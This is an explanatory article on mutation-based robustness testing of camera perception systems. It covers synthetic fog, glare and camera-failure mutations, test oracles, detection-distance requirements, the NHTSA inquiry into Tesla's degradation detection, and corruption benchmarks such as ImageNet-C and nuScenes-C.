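# Mutation-based robustness testing of perception systems before deployment

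## What mutation-based robustness testing is

Mutation-based robustness testing measures how much a perception system's performance drops when its sensor data degrades. Testers take recorded inputs for which they know the right answer, alter them to imitate fog, glare, a dirty lens or a failing sensor, and compare the system's results on the altered and original versions. Because real fog is rare and unpredictable, testers add it to recordings, which lets them test the same pedestrian on the same street in as much fog as they need before deploying the system.

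### What goes in and what comes out

A perception component is the part of a vehicle or robot that turns sensor data into information about the world. In the simplest case, it takes one camera image and outputs a list of detected objects. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot software, formally defines each detection as the coordinates of a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a set of probabilities over the possible classes. The detector's designers also set a confidence threshold, and the system discards every detection that scores below it. Other components assign a class to every pixel, and some driving networks output a steering angle instead of a list of objects.

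In an invented example, a small delivery vehicle drives through residential streets at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. It has one camera, which faces forward, and no lidar or radar. A detector looks for pedestrians in the camera's images. The vehicle's maker has recorded 1,000 images on ordinary days, and people have drawn boxes around the 2,000 pedestrians in them. The detector finds 1,800 of these pedestrians, so its recall (the share of real pedestrians that it detects) is 0.90. It also reports 100 pedestrians who do not exist, so its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) is 1,800 out of 1,900, or about 0.95.

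Those numbers are respectable for ordinary days, but they are averages over the recordings. If the recordings contain no fog, the numbers don't measure performance in fog.

A detector's recall on clean images can be very different from its recall on altered ones, as *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) shows. In this preprint, two high-school authors trained three detectors of quite different design to find missing people in drone images. Recall on clean images was between 0.745 and 0.891. When they darkened the images by 4.47 photographic stops, which leaves about one twenty-second of the light and corresponds to a dim dusk, recall fell to 0.000 for all three detectors on both datasets. Heavy rain reduced the recall of one detector, YOLOv11, only from 0.891 to 0.855 on one dataset, but from 0.769 to 0.056 on the other, possibly because the simulated streaks grew with the size of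 the image and the people in it did not. None of these results could have been predicted from the clean scores. The darkness was synthetic, but one of the detectors also found only 2 of 759 people in 300 real night photographs. Those photographs also showed an unfamiliar kind of scene, so the result can't be attributed to darkness alone.

The output also didn't show that the detector had missed someone. Boxes mostly vanished rather than drifting off the person, which left the same empty output that the detector gives for an empty field. On the invented delivery vehicle, a missed person would be indistinguishable from a clear road.

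Something similar may already have happened in traffic. In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration escalated its investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with the company's camera-based driver-assistance system. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the agency is concerned that the system failed to detect glare, dust and other things that impaired the cameras, or to warn the driver until immediately before a crash. The agency had reports of nine possibly related incidents, one fatal. The investigation was still open, so these are suspicions.

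### The basic loop

With the invented delivery vehicle, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Take a recorded image with one pedestrian and a hand-drawn box around her. Run the detector. It returns her with a confidence of 0.92.
2. Mutate the image by adding fog of a stated density.
3. Run the same detector on the foggy copy, with the same threshold, say 0.5.
4. Compare. The pedestrian now scores 0.31, which is below the threshold, so she has disappeared from the output.
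5. Repeat with the other images, with thinner and thicker fog, and then with glare, blur, dirt and dropped frames.

A *mutation* here is any controlled change to a recorded test input. (Many papers say "perturbation", and the benchmarks that follow ImageNet-C, a fixed suite of altered photographs, say "corruption".) It is often just a line of arithmetic. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes fog by blending each image $I$ with a pattern of smooth noise $M$, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

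$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha \cdot 255 \cdot M$$

The opacity $\alpha$ varies between 0.4 and 0.8. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If a pedestrian's dark jacket has the value 60 and the wall behind her 160, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $M = 0.8$ the jacket becomes 146 and the wall 186. The contrast the detector can use to find her falls from 100 to 40. The formula doesn't include distance, so apart from the noise pattern, pedestrians 10 metres and 50 metres away lose the same proportion of contrast, unlike in real fog.

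The pedestrian has not moved, so the original box is still correct. A tester can therefore get dozens of test cases from an image that people label only once. The need for a right answer also limits which mutations make sense. A *valid* mutation produces an input that could still occur in use and still has a right answer that can be determined. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of mutation from the literature and kept 32. They excluded rotations and reflections, among others, which can produce images that even a human could not use to choose a sensible driving command.

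The threshold in step 3 has to stay fixed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose it once, on clean images, because a drone goes into a mission with one threshold. Retuning it for each kind of weather would give better scores, but they would not describe the system that will actually fly.

The number of test conditions grows in step 5. Their nine mutations at three severities, plus the clean images, make 28 conditions, or 168 across three detectors and two datasets. *Severity* means the strength of the mutation, and a level number alone conveys little about it. In *RESBev* (2026), a paper on perception from several cameras at once, the three levels of darkness multiply the image's brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so the image darkens sharply from level 1 to level 2 but barely changes from level 2 to level 3. For camera failure, the same three levels mean one, two and four failed cameras. Where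 a physical unit exists, such as stops of light or metres of visibility, using it avoids the problem.

### Deciding when an output is wrong

A test's *oracle* is the rule for judging whether an output is right or wrong. In the loop above, the oracle compares the output with the hand-drawn box. No detector reproduces that box to the pixel, so the rule needs a tolerance, usually a minimum *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

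Suppose the hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6, which counts as a match under the usual threshold of 0.5. If the detector's box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. The one box then counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although a person glancing at the picture might well say the detector had found her.

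*Average precision* (AP) summarises a whole ranked list of detections. For example, a detector might make five detections in a scene with four pedestrians. In order of falling confidence, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision so far at each correct detection is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which contributes zero, so the average over the four is 2.75 / 4, or 0.69. After a fog mutation, the detector might make only three detections, which are right, wrong and right, and AP falls to (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the calculation. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP, and "mAP50" is mAP with an IoU limit of 0.5.

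AP does not depend on the confidence threshold, so it is useful alongside recall. If fog merely lowered every confidence score by the same amount, recall at the fixed threshold would fall sharply while AP stayed high, and lowering the threshold would recover the missed pedestrians. But no threshold would have restored one detector's performance on the darkened drone images, because its mAP50 on the high-altitude dataset had already fallen from 0.835 to 0.001 at the mildest of the three light levels.

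Testers also need to check precision. Under strong water glare, one of the other detectors kept much of its recall, but its false alarms rose from 33 to 655 and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513.

When an image has no hand-drawn box, testers can instead use a *metamorphic relation*, a relation that must hold between the outputs for an original input and a changed one. The textbook example is a program that computes sines. The tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.234, so the program contains a fault if it returns two different values. For the invented pedestrian detector, a tester could require that every detection remain in place when an image is dimmed by 20%, with an IoU of at least 0.5 between the old box and the new. If the detector finds three pedestrians before dimming and two after, it fails, and nobody has to label the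 images. But this test compares the detector only with its own earlier output, so it still passes if the detector misses a fourth pedestrian in both images. The software of Lambertenghi and colleagues supports both kinds of comparison, against the true answer and against the output for the unaltered image.

Whether a failure matters depends on the *operational design domain* (ODD), the places, weather, light and speeds for which the maker designed the system. The ODD of the invented vehicle is residential streets in daylight, at up to 30 km/h, with at least 100 metres of visibility. If the detector misses a pedestrian in simulated fog with 150 metres of visibility, the failure counts against it. At 40 metres the vehicle should not be driving at all, and the tester should check whether it detects that visibility is too low for its camera.

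### Planted faults and adversarial attacks

In most of software engineering, "mutation testing" means changing the program rather than its inputs. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) gives the example of flipping a single > to <. The engineer runs the existing tests on the altered program, called a mutant, and if at least one test fails, the mutant is "killed". The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, so killing 45 out of 50 gives a score of 90%. The same paper reports that researchers usually consider a score above 80% a sign of good tests.

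Mutation testing evaluates the test suite, so failures are a good sign that the tests can detect faults, whereas in robustness testing they reveal weaknesses in the detector. A "mutation score" in a report on a perception system could refer to either kind of testing, so it is worth checking which.

The confusion gets worse with neural networks, because researchers plant faults in those as well. Lu and colleagues mention DeepCrime, a tool with 35 kinds of planted fault derived from real ones. Their own method randomly switches off neurons while an object detector is running, then counts "misses", which are objects that only the original detector returned, and "ghosts", which are objects that only the mutant returned. A miss is not necessarily an error, since the original detector may have been wrong about the object.

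Like the mutations described here, an *adversarial attack* changes the input, but an opponent chooses the change. The attacker looks for the smallest alteration that produces a wrong output, typically one that a human eye cannot detect, and often finds it using the network's own gradients, which record how each pixel affects the output. An attack tests whether *any* harmful input exists close to a given image, while robustness testing measures how the detector performs under a named condition at a named strength. Fog is not chosen to target a detector's weak spots, so a good result in fog is no evidence of resistance to an attacker. The two can overlap, and *RobOT* (2021) notes that several research groups have used well-known attack methods simply to generate test cases.

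### Origins

The ideas are older than deep learning. Richard Lipton proposed program mutation as a student in 1971 and published it with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in 1978. T.Y. Chen introduced metamorphic testing in a technical report in 1998. In 2017, two tools applied these ideas to neural networks for driving. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but much of the vocabulary comes from them.

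*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) looks for errors without paying people to label images. It runs three networks on the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. If two steer left and one steers right, at least one of them is wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes this as a *pseudo-oracle*. The prefix is fair, since the comparison misses any error that all three networks share. The tool alters each image step by step, following the gradients to increase the disagreement. It can brighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a small rectangle, or scatter tiny black rectangles over it to imitate dirt on the lens. In the best-known example, a network correctly steered left at a bend, but steered right into the guardrail when shown a slightly darker version of the same image. The method partly resembles an adversarial attack, in that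 it searches for bad cases, but it limits the search to more or less realistic changes.

The search was also designed to increase *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate at least once. Pei and colleagues meant it to replace code coverage, the share of program lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is useless here because, for most of their networks, a single random image ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

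Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, a group that overlaps with the first, got by with one network at a time. They applied nine transformations, among them blur, rotation, rain and fog, to images from a public driving challenge, and started from a simple metamorphic relation: the steering angle should stay the same. Taken strictly, that relation produces false alarms everywhere, since there is more than one safe angle for any bend. So they relaxed it. The squared error on the altered image, measured against the human driver's angle, could be up to λ times the network's average squared error on the original images. (With that change the test needs a label again, which takes away part of the attraction.)

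At λ = 5 the tool reported 6,339 errors in three networks. The researchers checked them by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective. Fog accounts for 4,448 of the errors, and 4,112 of those come from a single network. The count also depends on λ, with fog yielding 9,018 errors at λ = 1 and 2,801 at λ = 10. The test is lenient at λ = 5. If the published figures are correct, one network had an average squared error of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees of steering, so it could be wrong by almost 14 degrees before the test reported an error. Neuron coverage had a correlation of 0.78 with the steering angle for one network and about −0.1 for the other two, which is weak support for using it as a guide.

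Tian and colleagues made their rain and fog with Photoshop filters and acknowledged that the results might not be exactly reproducible in reality. They tested only steering, not braking or acceleration. Because the images were recordings, no car responded to a wrong steering angle, so the tests could not show whether an error in one frame would cause a crash or be corrected in the next.

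## Stating what the system must do in degraded conditions

In the DeepTest experiments, the researchers could raise or lower the number of fog errors by changing their tolerance, because nothing outside the test determined how large a steering error was acceptable. A requirement sets that limit by specifying a condition, how severe it may become, and what the system must still do. The tester writes the requirement before altering any images, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark to suit the results.

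A system can meet such a requirement either by continuing to work or by recognising that its sensor data are no longer good enough and warning the driver or stopping in time. The second approach is called *degradation detection*. If the vehicle has already pulled over in thick fog, a detector that misses people does no harm.

The hypothetical delivery vehicle must keep detecting pedestrians in fog down to its limit of 100 metres of visibility, and it must stop when the fog is thicker. It can't warn a driver instead, because nobody is on board.

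### From stopping distance to detection distance

"The detector shall work in fog" is untestable. The maker has to work out how far ahead the vehicle needs to detect a pedestrian, which depends on how quickly it can stop:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time between the camera image and the start of braking, and $a$ the deceleration. At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), with $t$ = 0.5 seconds and $a$ = 4 m/s², the vehicle covers 4.2 metres before it brakes and 8.7 metres while braking, or about 13 metres in all. The maker therefore requires detection by 20 metres.

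The 7-metre margin shrinks when it rains. If the wet road allows only 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 18 metres. At 1.5 m/s², on packed snow, it takes 27 metres, so the vehicle would have to drive more slowly. Rain and snow affect the brakes as well as the camera, so a maker who tests the detector on rainy images should not assume dry-road braking. Speed matters even more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the vehicle would need 31 metres to stop.

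The margin amounts to 0.86 seconds on a dry road, or eight images at ten per second, but only two images on the wet road. The requirement therefore has to count pedestrians rather than images. A recall of 0.90 could mean that the system misses each pedestrian in one image out of ten, which the vehicle can usually tolerate, or that it misses one pedestrian in ten entirely. A test on unrelated single images gives 0.90 in both cases.

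The maker's recordings contain boxes but no distances, so the maker must convert the 20 metres to pixels. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object $H$ metres high at a distance of $d$ metres appears $1000\,H/d$ pixels high. At 20 metres, an adult of 1.7 metres is 85 pixels high and a child of 1.1 metres is 55. The average recall from the ordinary recordings also includes adults at 60 metres, who are 28 pixels high and don't matter yet at this speed, and adults at 5 metres, who are 340 pixels high and easy to find. The maker can learn little from either group about the people at 20 metres.

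The finished requirement might read as follows (the percentages are as invented as the vehicle):

> In daylight fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, the detector finds at least 98% of unobstructed pedestrians by the time they are 20 metres away, at the confidence threshold used in service. This share is at most one percentage point lower than on the same recordings without fog.

The 20 metres comes from the braking formula, but the 98% depends on how often people step in front of the vehicle and how much risk the maker is allowed to accept. It is the least firmly grounded part of the requirement. The formula also doesn't help with a child who runs out from between parked cars 8 metres ahead, because she is already inside the stopping distance and only a lower speed would protect her.

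### Recognising that the camera cannot see

When visibility is below 100 metres, the correct output is "stop" whether or not a pedestrian is in the image, so an empty foggy street is a valid test. The tester needs image sequences rather than single images, because recognising the fog too late is also a failure.

Suppose the invented vehicle drives into fog that reduces visibility from 100 to 40 metres over 50 metres of road, and the maker wants it to stop by the end of that stretch. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 17 metres, which leaves 33 metres, or 3.9 seconds, for the vehicle to recognise the fog and begin to brake.

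Glare can arrive much faster. When the vehicle turns a corner into low sun, the camera may lose sight of the road between one image and the next, and the vehicle then travels its whole stopping distance without seeing the road. If the last good image showed 20 clear metres, and stopping takes 13, the vehicle has 0.86 seconds to recognise the glare if it is to stop within those 20 metres. This assumes that nobody walks into the road in the meantime. Where that assumption is unreasonable, the maker must require the detector to keep working in glare or the vehicle to take such corners more slowly.

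The test also has to include clear weather, because a vehicle that never moves would pass every fog test. Suppose the tester plays 200 foggy sequences and 2,000 clear ones, each a minute long. The vehicle stops in time in 196 of the foggy sequences, too late in 3 and not at all in 1. It also stops needlessly in 10 of the clear ones, or once every 200 minutes. The maker will be tempted to reduce these needless stops by making the fog detection less sensitive, and should have to show how that affects the four foggy sequences the vehicle failed.

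### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, centres on degradation detection. When the US regulator, NHTSA, opened the case in October 2024, its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. At that stage, NHTSA described the alleged problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

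By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes and narrowed its allegation. According to its closing summary of that preliminary evaluation (2026), the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If that account is correct, the system failed in these crashes both to track the vehicle ahead and to give the driver time to take over.

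Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it also announced that it would examine six more incidents (NHTSA's opening summary of the engineering analysis, 2026). Nine crashes can't give a crash rate for fog or glare anyway, because nobody has published how far these cars drive in such conditions. NHTSA later requested mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by weather.

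The request itself is the most useful document here for anyone writing requirements. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects, and the maximum distance at which it classifies them, in clear conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. For conditions that vary in strength, Tesla also had to give the physical parameters, such as the visibility range. These distances are the same kind of figure as the delivery vehicle's 20 metres, but for a real car.

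For degradation detection, NHTSA asked in which conditions FSD keeps driving, in which it hands control to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction to vision once it comes into view, how long passes between recognition and any alert, and how long between the alert and disengagement. For two of Tesla's "failsafe" updates, it requested the counts of correct and incorrect triggers and the number of training and test examples that contained fog, glare or airborne dust. It separately asked whether changes meant to reduce false braking had caused the system to miss more real cases.

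The letter also mentions a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. A component test would show no difference between the two versions, since the software recognises the same conditions in both. Where a human has to take over, the requirement must also cover whether that person notices the warning and has time to act on it.

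Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, but the analysis may not lead to one. The allegation remains unproven. The published documents don't show which tests Tesla ran in fog or glare before release, although NHTSA has asked for this information.

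### Ways of recognising a failure

A requirement for detection distance in fog needs a rule for what counts as a detection. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a robustness requirement specify a precisely defined change to the input, the permitted range of that change, and what should happen to each output. Outputs that should stay the same are called *invariant*, and those that should change with the image are called *equivariant*. Slight noise should not change any of a detector's outputs. If the tester shifts the image 30 pixels to the right, every box should also move 30 pixels to the right and keep its size and class.

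For fog, glare and noise, the tester can reuse the original label. This is the best rule available when labels exist, since it compares the detector with the truth. It inherits any mistakes in the labels, including people whom the labellers overlooked. It also needs some care when the mutation hides someone completely. If dirt on the lens covers a pedestrian, no detector could find her in that image, but she is still standing in the road. Counting her as the detector's error is harsh, and deleting her from the results is worse, so the tester should move the case to the degradation test. (Whether a heavily altered image is still a fair test is a question for the construction of the mutations.)

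Testing with a misaligned camera requires transforming the label. Shifts are easy, but rotations are awkward because the boxes stay upright. If the pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels is rotated by 10 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it is about 57 by 105 pixels, with about 50% more area than the original. A box of the original size inside this larger one has an IoU with it of only 0.67. A tight box around the leaning pedestrian would be between the two sizes, so part of the apparent loss comes from the geometry of the label rather than the detector. A mistake in the code that transforms the labels would also look like a detector failure.

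Without labels, the tester must rely on a metamorphic relation, here the rule that the outputs for the original and altered images must agree within a tolerance. This makes every recording from a fleet usable, but the rule misses errors that appear in both outputs. Suppose a street scene contains three pedestrians. On the clear image, the detector finds two of them, misses the third and mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian. In fog, it finds only one, still misses the third and still reports the bin. Comparing the foggy output with the labels reveals two misses and a false alarm, while comparing it with the clear output reveals only the newly missed pedestrian. If the fog happened to make the third pedestrian easier to find, the rule would count that improvement as a failure.

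Comparison with the truth can also be too lenient if the pass mark is relative. The later paper *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) defines *correctness-preservation* as performance on altered images that is at least as good as on the originals. In its example, an image classifier passes because it recognises one of three original pictures and two of six altered ones, which is 33% in both cases. The paper's *prediction-preservation* is the agreement rule with the least altered images as the reference. The same classifier fails this test because it keeps its answer on all three slightly altered pictures but on only five of all six. Neither result shows that the classifier is accurate enough for use in a vehicle, which is why the delivery vehicle's requirement has a minimum of 98% as well as a maximum loss.

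Hu and colleagues also argue that measuring agreement can reveal weaknesses that measuring accuracy misses. One of their examples is a network that ranked second of seven for preserving its accuracy on JPEG-compressed images, but last for agreement. The task has two classes, car and no car, so whenever the network changes its answer, one of the two answers is wrong. A network that is right on 99.4% of the originals and 96.6% of the compressed images can therefore change its answer on at most 4.0% of them, but the paper reports about 6.4%. Either the agreement figure refers to finer classes or the table contains an error. In the other example, on noisy images, the networks ranked first and second-to-last for agreement differ by 0.12 percentage points. These examples are weak evidence for adding the agreement rule where good labels exist, and the rule is mainly useful for recordings that nobody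 has labelled.

### Thresholds drawn from human vision

A requirement must also state how far an image can degrade before the requirement no longer applies. The delivery vehicle's maker takes that limit from the operational design domain. Hu and colleagues in Toronto base it on human judgement, reasoning that a change to an image should not affect the machine's output if it does not affect a person's judgement.

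In the 2020 version, Hu and colleagues used a formula, rather than new experiments with people, to predict whether a human would notice a distortion. They increased the noise on one street photograph until the formula classified it as visible, which gave a permitted noise variance of up to 0.067. When they ran the object detector YOLOv4 on the photograph with much weaker noise, of variance 0.001, it now mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original.

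They concluded that using this version of YOLO in automated driving would be unsafe. One photograph is little support for that, and finding the car was an improvement. The limit also looks doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as such small variances suggest, a variance of 0.067 means a typical deviation of about 66 out of 255 grey levels, which anyone would see. Using a formula instead of asking people is therefore risky. The example does show that a detector's output can change under a distortion far below the limit.

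For the 2022 paper, the group showed pictures to about 2,000 participants on a crowdsourcing platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The experiment produced 80,000 answers, half of them on unaltered pictures.

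The researchers then had to turn these answers into a permitted range. The settings of a mutation make a poor scale, because brightening a dark photograph can help a viewer while brightening a pale one hides the object. Hu and colleagues instead measured each change by its visual effect:

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

VIF, or visual information fidelity, is a formula for how much of the original's visual information survives. A $\Delta_v$ of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that everything has gone. (Invisible changes and improvements count as 0.) The researchers sorted the image pairs by $\Delta_v$, smoothed the results, and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. Everything below that point is the range that the machine must tolerate. They repeated the experiment with some of the changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures:

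| Change to the image | Limit for correct answers, ImageNet photographs | Limit for unchanged answers, ImageNet photographs | Limit for correct answers, CIFAR-10 | Limit for unchanged answers, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

People tolerate a lot of damage to the larger photographs but, in most cases, much less to the tiny ones, so a maker cannot reuse these limits for a different camera. The contrast row is odd because people's answers apparently became unstable at 0.28 on good photographs but only at 0.86 on bad ones. The researchers checked the stability of their ImageNet curves by recalculating them from random samples of 60% of the images, and the curves matched. This is a weak test because each sample is part of the full set it was compared with.

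To test a network, they applied changes of random strength within the permitted range and required, with 95% confidence, that it do no worse than on the originals. None of the 13 networks passed. The researchers found this unsurprising because nobody had trained the networks on such a wide range of changes, but the pass rule may explain the result just as much. Noise reduced ResNet50's accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 would have had to score a full percentage point better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, which was impossible because it was already right on 99.5% of the clean ones. Requiring no loss at all is unworkable with a limited number of test images. The maker has to state how much loss is acceptable and then test enough images to measure it.

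The group's later study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is larger and avoids a single cut-off. It collected answers from 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of change, this time with 16 categories to choose from. It plotted accuracy against $\Delta_v$ from 0 to 1, for people and for networks, and compared the areas under the curves. For example, if the human curve has an area of 0.80 and the average human lead over a network is 0.10 (counting zero wherever the network is ahead), the network scores 1 − 0.10/0.80, or 0.875. No network matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better at particular strengths of change.

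Both studies concern identifying what is in an image, but a vehicle also has to know where each object is. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso et al., 2023) extended the approach to object detection by treating the location of an object and its classification as separate steps. A restriction that is harder to remove is that VIF only handles changes to pixels, so it can't be used to set a limit for a camera that has shifted or rotated.

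A more basic objection is that human ability may be the wrong bar. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem too high for present systems, but it could equally be too low. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, consider the case in which machines recognise objects better than people do. In that case, a human limit would excuse failures that a better machine could avoid. The experiment also probably underestimates what an attentive person could recognise on the road. The researchers limited the glimpse to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between brains and networks fair, but a driver can look for longer and sees things move.

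The human limit also does not depend on the vehicle's speed. It is the same at 30 km/h, where the delivery vehicle needs 13 metres to stop, as at 50 km/h, where it would need 31. If neither people nor the detector can see a pedestrian 20 metres away in fog, the detector has met the human standard, but the vehicle can still hit her. The maker can reasonably use human data as a minimum, since the public is unlikely to accept a vehicle that misses someone any passer-by can see. But the required detection distance of 20 metres has to be based on the vehicle's stopping distance, and if the fog is too thick to detect a pedestrian that far away, the vehicle has to stop.

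## What ready-made benchmarks test and what they leave out

The easiest way for the maker of the invented delivery vehicle to start testing is to download an existing benchmark. Several research groups publish sets of altered images along with the code that alters them. No such set can show that the detector meets the requirement of finding 98% of pedestrians by the time they are 20 metres away, because the images come from other cameras and the scores combine results for near and distant objects. A benchmark can still reveal weaknesses early if it contains the degradations that matter and the detector hasn't already been trained on them.

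### ImageNet-C and its descendants

Most of these sets descend from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors).
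- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

With five severities for each corruption, every photograph has 75 altered copies. Some corruptions include a random element, so the fog differs from image to image. The network only has to name the object in the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one extra corruption per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, a spatter of rain or mud on the lens, and changed colour saturation) so developers can try out ideas without using the test itself.

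In early results, ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, misnamed 23.9% of the clean photographs, while the older AlexNet misnamed 43.5%. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on the altered photographs, but only because it started from a lower error rate. On average, the corruptions raised its error rate by 1.05 times as much as they raised AlexNet's.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or shifting. When only the scale changed, a smaller network, ResNet-18, gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. On a vehicle, that would look like a pedestrian repeatedly disappearing from the detector's output and reappearing.

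*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to three collections with labelled objects. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept 60% of its average precision on Pascal-C, 50% on COCO-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C. The worst result was on Cityscapes, which is the closest of the three to the delivery vehicle's work because it shows streets and contains many small objects. Pascal-C also has a more lenient scoring rule, which accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. A maker therefore can't expect a detector to keep the same share of its precision on different collections.

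The same severity level can change an image by very different amounts depending on the corruption. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each level changes COCO photographs, using measures including the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when an altered image is closer to the original. At level 1, spatter gives 38.7 decibels and fog 13.9, so the mildest fog produces roughly 300 times the squared pixel error of the mildest spatter. Elastic distortion changes the image less at level 3 (18.7 decibels) than at level 1 (14.4 decibels). "Robust up to level 3" therefore represents different amounts of pixel change depending on the corruption, although pixel differences don't measure how hard an image is for a detector.

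Becker and colleagues point out that elastic distortion causes another problem in detection. It moves parts of the picture but leaves the labelled boxes where they were, so some of the measured loss comes from errors in the labels. The rotated pedestrian in the previous section has the same problem.

### Failed cameras and lost frames

ImageNet-C consists of single photographs, so it can't represent the failure of one camera among six. *RoboBEV* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such cases, and *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong et al., 2024) extended it to 33 networks. These networks combine images from six cameras around a car into a single map seen from above. The altered recordings, called nuScenes-C, cover three severities of eight corruptions: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, a reduced number of colours, failed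 cameras and lost frames. As severity rises, the camera corruption disables two, four and then five of the six cameras, and the frame corruption drops frames with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 and then 5/6.

*RESBev* adopts this protocol but adds noise and three adversarial attacks and drops motion blur and the reduced number of colours. An average over its ten types therefore can't be compared with an average over the eight in nuScenes-C.

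When cameras failed in *RoboBEV*, the network BEVerse kept 68% of its overall score but only 33% of its mean average precision, which fell from 0.351 to 0.116. The overall score hides much of this loss because half of the score depends on how accurately the network places, sizes and orients the objects it still finds. The 33% is close to what the loss of coverage would suggest, since an average of 3.7 of the six cameras have failed across the three levels and the remaining cameras cover about 39% of the surroundings.

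Benchmark results are more useful when nobody could have predicted them. On clean recordings, a smaller version of the network BEVerse scored 0.467 and the network DETR3D scored 0.422. In darkness, BEVerse kept 13% of its score and DETR3D kept 66%. A maker who chose between them by their clean scores would have picked BEVerse, which barely works at night.

Xie and colleagues also tested networks that combine cameras with lidar. BEVFusion scored 0.714 with both sensors and 0.680 when the camera images were black. When the researchers kept only the lidar points from the 90 degrees in front of the car, its score fell to 0.334, well below the 0.412 of a version trained with cameras alone. The network had learned to depend on lidar, so the cameras were a poor backup when most of the lidar data was missing.

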